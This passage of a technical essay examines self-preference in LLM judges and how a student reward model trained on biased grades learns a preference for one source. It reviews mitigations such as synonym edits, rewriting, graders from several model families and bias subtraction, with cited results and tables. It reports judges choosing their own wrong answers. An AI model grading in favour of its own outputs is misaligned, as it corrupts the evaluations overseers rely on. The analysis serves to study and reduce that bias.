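If the text of an answer reveals its source, deleting the source column won't stop a student from learning a source preference. Developers can also edit the answers, select them differently, use other graders or correct the grades. None of these methods deals with label-driven preference, inferred authorship and feature-driven preference all at once.

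### What would be enough

Let $x$ be the text the student reads, $q(x)$ its quality, and $s$ equal to 1 if A wrote the answer and 0 if B did. The student can't favor either source among equally good answers if

$$P(s=1\mid x)=P(s=1\mid q(x)),$$

which means that the text reveals no more about the source than its quality does. A's and B's equally good answers then get the same average score from any student, even one trained on biased grades.

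A stricter goal would be text that reveals nothing about its source, but this destroys information when one source is better. Suppose A and B each answer 100 questions, and A gets 80 right and B gets 40. Anyone who attributes every correct answer to A and every wrong one to B names the right source 70% of the time. To remove this clue, developers would have to make correct answers equally common in both sets, for instance by disguising 40 of A's correct answers as wrong ones. A student could then tell right from wrong in only 160 of the 200 cases. The realistic target in this example is therefore 70% attribution accuracy rather than the 50% expected from guessing.

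A student that meets that target can still give inaccurate scores. If A's answers got a bonus $b$ because of their label, and A wrote two thirds of the correct answers and a quarter of the wrong ones, the student adds two thirds of $b$ to correct answers and a quarter of $b$ to wrong ones. This exaggerates the value of being correct but doesn't favor A among equally good answers.

### Editing before or after grading

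Developers can edit the answers before the grader reads them or only before the student does. If they edit only the student's copies, the full source preference remains in the grades. The student can then learn part of that preference from any trace of the source that survives the editing, and any ranking of A against B based on the grades is biased. The student must also receive edited answers when it is later used, because its behavior on unedited text is untested.

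If editing the grader's copies of the answers makes the grades fair, the student can safely read the originals, unless one source writes better answers than the others. The student may then use the source as a shortcut for quality, as the models trained by Song and colleagues did with shop names.

Hiding the source label from the grader is the simplest change, and telling the grader to ignore the label is a poor substitute. When Song and colleagues told five models that a shop's web address had no relation to a product's price, the favored shop's share of choices changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Adding the same price to both product descriptions, which had listed no price, reduced that share by 3 to 28 points. The models had apparently used the shop to guess the price, so a grader may rely less on a label if the answer contains the information the grader needs.

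### Replacing two words

Even after the label is removed, a grader may still infer from the text that it wrote an answer. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether small edits could prevent this. Their models read long passages, chose one of four answers to a question and explained the choice. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's, in pairs where exactly one was correct. The researchers discarded any verdict that changed when they swapped the order of the two answers.

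In the pairs where the judge's own answer was the wrong one, judges that claimed to have written an answer tended to prefer it ($r=0.63$). The researchers then had Llama-3.3-70B replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The table gives results for four of the nine judges, and its recognition figures cover all pairs, including those where the judge's own answer was correct.

| Judge | Chose its own wrong answer, original (%) | Chose its own wrong answer, edited (%) | Recognized its own answer, original (%) | Recognized its own answer, edited (%) |
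|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 73.2 | 66.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.2 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.7 | 68.6 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

The edits reduced recognition and preference only slightly. Three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. They probably made some of those choices because they couldn't see the mistake, and the experiment had no baseline like the one Roytburg and colleagues used to account for this. Mistral-Small's preference fell the most although its recognition barely changed, so the edits may also reduce preference in some way that doesn't involve recognition.

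The edits are unlikely to have had this effect by making the writing worse. The same edits affected judges much less when both answers came from other models. Thirty human annotators also compared 500 answers with their edited versions, with five annotators per answer, and showed no detectable preference. With 2,500 judgments, a preference of more than about two percentage points either way should have been noticeable.

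The edits can also make a judge reject its own answer when that answer is correct. Suppose a judge's own answer is correct in 70 of 100 pairs, and the edit lowers its chance of choosing that answer by 5 percentage points in every pair. On average, the judge would lose 3.5 correct verdicts and gain 1.5. Across all pairs, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, by up to 5.4 points, but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, a strong judge that overestimated how often its own answers were right.

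Developers have to know which answer is the judge's own to apply this method. Mahbub and Feng did not test editing both answers. Replacing two words also does little to hide the source from a student, since a trained classifier can identify the source even when the words are shuffled.

### When the judge paraphrases its competitor

Mahbub and Feng tried a more thorough edit, in which each judge paraphrased the other model's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. They expected this to work better, but the judges recognized their own answers more often and chose their own wrong answers more often.

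The researchers propose that judges also favor answers they agree with. Once both answers are in the same style, they differ mainly in which option they defend, and the judge picks the answer defending the option it chose earlier. It may also identify that answer as its own for the same reason. This would explain why recognition and preference rose together without recognition causing the preference.

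The researchers set style against agreement by attaching the judge's explanation to the other model's correct option and the other model's explanation to the judge's wrong option. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option when they had written its explanation, while the two weaker ones became less likely to. The stronger judges may have favored their own style, but they may also have written better explanations. Similarly, the paraphrase may have left out details that made the other model's answer convincing, since the annotators checked only the synonym edits.

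If a judge prefers its own answers partly because it agrees with them, changing their style can't remove that part of the preference. Mahbub and Feng point out that eliminating it would require a judge whose verdicts don't depend on what it believes is correct. But a judge needs those beliefs to be useful, so the goal can only be to correct the mistaken ones, for example by giving the judge a reference answer.

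### Rewriting every answer with a third model

A third model can also rewrite all the answers in its own style instead of imitating the judge's. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in either an "attractive" or a humorous style. They measured self-preference against a panel of other models as before, but removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel.

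| Judge | New style | Self-preference before (points) | Self-preference after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base model | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base model | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, post-trained | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The drop for the small Llama model is about 58 of the 500 questions, which is hard to attribute to chance. For the largest Qwen model, it is only four. Style therefore seems to explain much of the preference in some judges, and the content of the answers may explain the rest.

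The researchers compared embeddings of the original and rewritten answers to check that rewriting preserved the content, and the embeddings largely overlapped. This check could easily miss a changed number or a dropped condition. Rewriting the answers in a common style also hides a real difference between the sources if clear explanation is part of quality. Developers should therefore have people grade a sample of answers before and after rewriting.

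Rewriting is less reliable for hiding the source from the student. A new classifier trained on rewritten answers can still find the signatures of the models that wrote the originals, and the student also learns from the rewritten text. If the rewriting model is also one of the sources, its own answers may change less than the others, making them easier to spot.

### Using answers from a single source

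Developers can also compare only answers written by the same model. *More is Less* (2025) describes a design in which the model being trained writes several answers to each prompt and a reward model picks the best and the worst for the training pair. Since one model wrote both answers, a constant bonus for its text raises both scores equally and doesn't affect the comparison. In another design from the same paper, GPT-4o writes every preferred answer and the model being trained writes every rejected one, so the source alone is enough to predict which answer is preferred.

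Using answers from a single source removes the label's effect and the average effect of inferred authorship, but it doesn't remove a preference for particular features of the answers. In the earlier example, A adds 0.5 points for cautious openings, which 80% of its answers have. A student trained only on A's answers can still learn this rule, because a fifth of them lack a cautious opening. It then favors A over B by the same 0.3 points as A does.

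This design also limits what the student can learn about quality. If A makes the same mistake in all its answers to a question, no pair will teach the student to penalize it.

### Mixing sources and balancing quality

When developers need several sources, they should prevent any one of them from always having the better answer. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied the extreme case in which a larger model always writes the preferred answer and a smaller one always writes the rejected one. If a stylistic feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the preferred answers and $p_r$ of the rejected ones, this feature alone predicts the label with accuracy

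$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\left|p_c-p_r\right|.$$

If the larger model uses headings in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 20%, a student that looks only for headings is right 75% of the time. More data of the same kind doesn't make this clue less reliable.

A simple classifier that saw only the formatting of answers to math problems ranked a preferred answer above a rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another. Models trained on answers from such fixed model pairs learned to separate preferred from rejected answers far better than models trained on answers from many models ranked by a judge, but they improved less on benchmarks. Across four benchmarks, a small OLMo model gained 4.8 points on average with the judge-ranked data and lost 0.1 points with the fixed model pairs. Curci and colleagues did not vary style separately during training, so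 other differences between the two kinds of data could also be the cause.

Adding more sources helped somewhat, even without a judge. With nine source models sorted into three tiers by ability, three of the four models trained had higher average scores than with fixed pairs. But top-tier answers were always preferred and bottom-tier answers always rejected, so a student that recognized all nine styles could still have predicted every label without judging quality.

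Balancing removes that shortcut by giving each source the better answer equally often at every level of quality. This worked for Song and colleagues' models, but their training labels were fair. If the grades used as labels already favor one source, balancing doesn't remove that bias.

Developers also need to balance the data using a measure of quality other than the biased grades. Suppose A gives a 7 both to its own answers that deserve a 6.5 and to B's answers that deserve a 7. If developers balance the dataset on these grades, the average grade is the same for both sources. But a student that can judge quality and recognize A's style can still learn the half-point bonus, because A's weaker answers get the same grade as B's better ones.

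### Using graders from several families

If four graders score every answer and only one of them favors A, averaging their scores cuts A's bonus to a quarter. If each grader favors a different source by the same amount, the bonuses cancel out in comparisons between those sources.

The panel of Awuni and colleagues comes close to this, since each of the four judges favored its own family. Averaging the four judges' results leaves each family with a quarter of the lift it got from its own judge, or between 0.9 and 2.1 points, so one family's advantage over another is at most about 1.3 points. A fifth family with no judge on the panel would get no such lift and be at a disadvantage against all four.

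Graders from different companies can still share preferences and mistakes, and averaging their grades doesn't remove these. Mahbub and Feng recommend taking a majority vote and excluding the model under evaluation from the panel, but they give no results for voting. When graders give scores rather than choose between answers, exclusion also means that each source is scored by a different panel, so a source may benefit from more generous graders.

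When developers can use only one judge, they can change how it compares the answers. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but most of this came from one judge, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. The method may stop one appealing feature from determining the verdict, but it can't help if the judge favors its own answers on most of the five criteria.

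### Subtracting the estimated preference

Developers can also correct the grades before training. They estimate how much the grader favors each source, for example by comparing its grades with those of other judges on the same answers, and subtract that amount. The student doesn't see the source labels, but the analyst needs them, so this correction is impossible if the pipeline deletes them at the start.

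Subtracting a judge's self-preference requires a good estimate of it. In an experiment on math problems where judges reasoned before giving a verdict, Roytburg and colleagues measured an apparent self-preference of 16.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The figure fell to −7.3 after they accounted for how often the judge also chose other models' wrong answers. Subtracting 16.2 points would have penalized the judge's own answers for a preference it didn't have.

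Subtracting the right amount removes a label-driven preference from every grade, but it only makes the averages equal when the preference is feature-driven. The grader in the earlier example adds 0.5 points for cautious openings and so favors A by 0.3 points, which the developers subtract from all of A's grades. If each source supplies half the answers, the openings are unrelated to quality and the student sees no other clue to the source, the corrected grades are still 0.32 points higher on average for answers with a cautious opening than for equally good ones without. The student learns this difference and favors A by 0.19 points.

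The correction loses much of its effect because it depends on a label the student isn't given. A student that could identify the source perfectly would learn the whole correction and favor neither model. Subtracting 0.5 points from every answer with a cautious opening, whichever model wrote it, would be better, but this requires knowing which feature the grader rewards.

The table lists which kind of preference each method reduces in the grades.

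| Method | Label-driven | Inferred authorship | Feature-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the label from the grader | Removes it | No effect | No effect |
| Replace a few words before grading | No effect | May reduce it | Little effect |
| Have a third model rewrite answers before grading | No effect | May reduce it | Reduces the part due to style |
| Use answers from a single source | Cancels it | Cancels the average | No effect |
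| Balance sources across quality | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Average graders from several families | Reduces it | Reduces it | Reduces tastes the graders don't share |
| Subtract the estimated preference | Removes it if the estimate is right | Corrects the average | Corrects the average |
| Edit only the student's copies | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Balancing and editing the student's copies of the answers can still help the student, by preventing it from using an answer's source as a shortcut for judging quality or by hiding the features that convey the preference.

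### A check with a classifier

Developers can test whether their changes worked by training a classifier to predict the source from exactly what the student sees. They should build it from the same starting model as the student, so that it has similar knowledge of style, and test it on new questions. They should then compare its accuracy with the accuracy that quality alone allows, which was 70% in the first example.

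A classifier that identifies the source shows that the student could favor it, but not that it does. For the second step, developers need new answers with reference grades $r$ from people who don't know the sources. Let $h(x)$ be the student's score and $\hat P(x)$ the classifier's probability that A wrote the answer. They then fit

$$h(x)-r=c_0+c_1\hat P(x)+\text{noise}.$$

If $c_1$ is positive, the student overrates answers that look like A's. For an ideal student that learned a label-driven bonus, $c_1$ equals the size of the bonus if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. The test should use sources of similar quality, because otherwise a student that underestimates all quality differences would seem biased against the better source. Also comparing errors by true source would catch a preference based on clues the classifier missed.

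A positive result could also reflect a preference of the student's starting model, which a student trained on fair grades would reveal.

A null result can come from either step. If the classifier does no better than quality alone allows, a better one might still find further traces of the source. Curci and colleagues' formula also shows why developers should check each topic separately. If A uses headings in 80% of its math answers and 20% of its programming answers, and B does the reverse, headings don't help identify the source overall, but within each topic they identify it 80% of the time.

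If the classifier succeeds but $c_1$ is close to zero, the precision of the estimate matters. With 2,000 test answers and errors that vary by about 1 point, the standard error of $c_1$ is about 0.05 when the source is 98% predictable. It rises to about 0.10 when the source is 73.5% predictable and all answers are equally uncertain, so the test could easily miss a bonus of 0.15 points.

A precise estimate near zero is good evidence that the student doesn't favor A's recognizable style on average for answers like those tested. It doesn't show that the grades are fair, because the student could still learn the preference with more training. If the people who set the reference grades share the grader's tastes, their grades will contain the same preference and the test won't detect it. The result also doesn't extend to answers from new models or from an assistant trained to score highly with the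 student.
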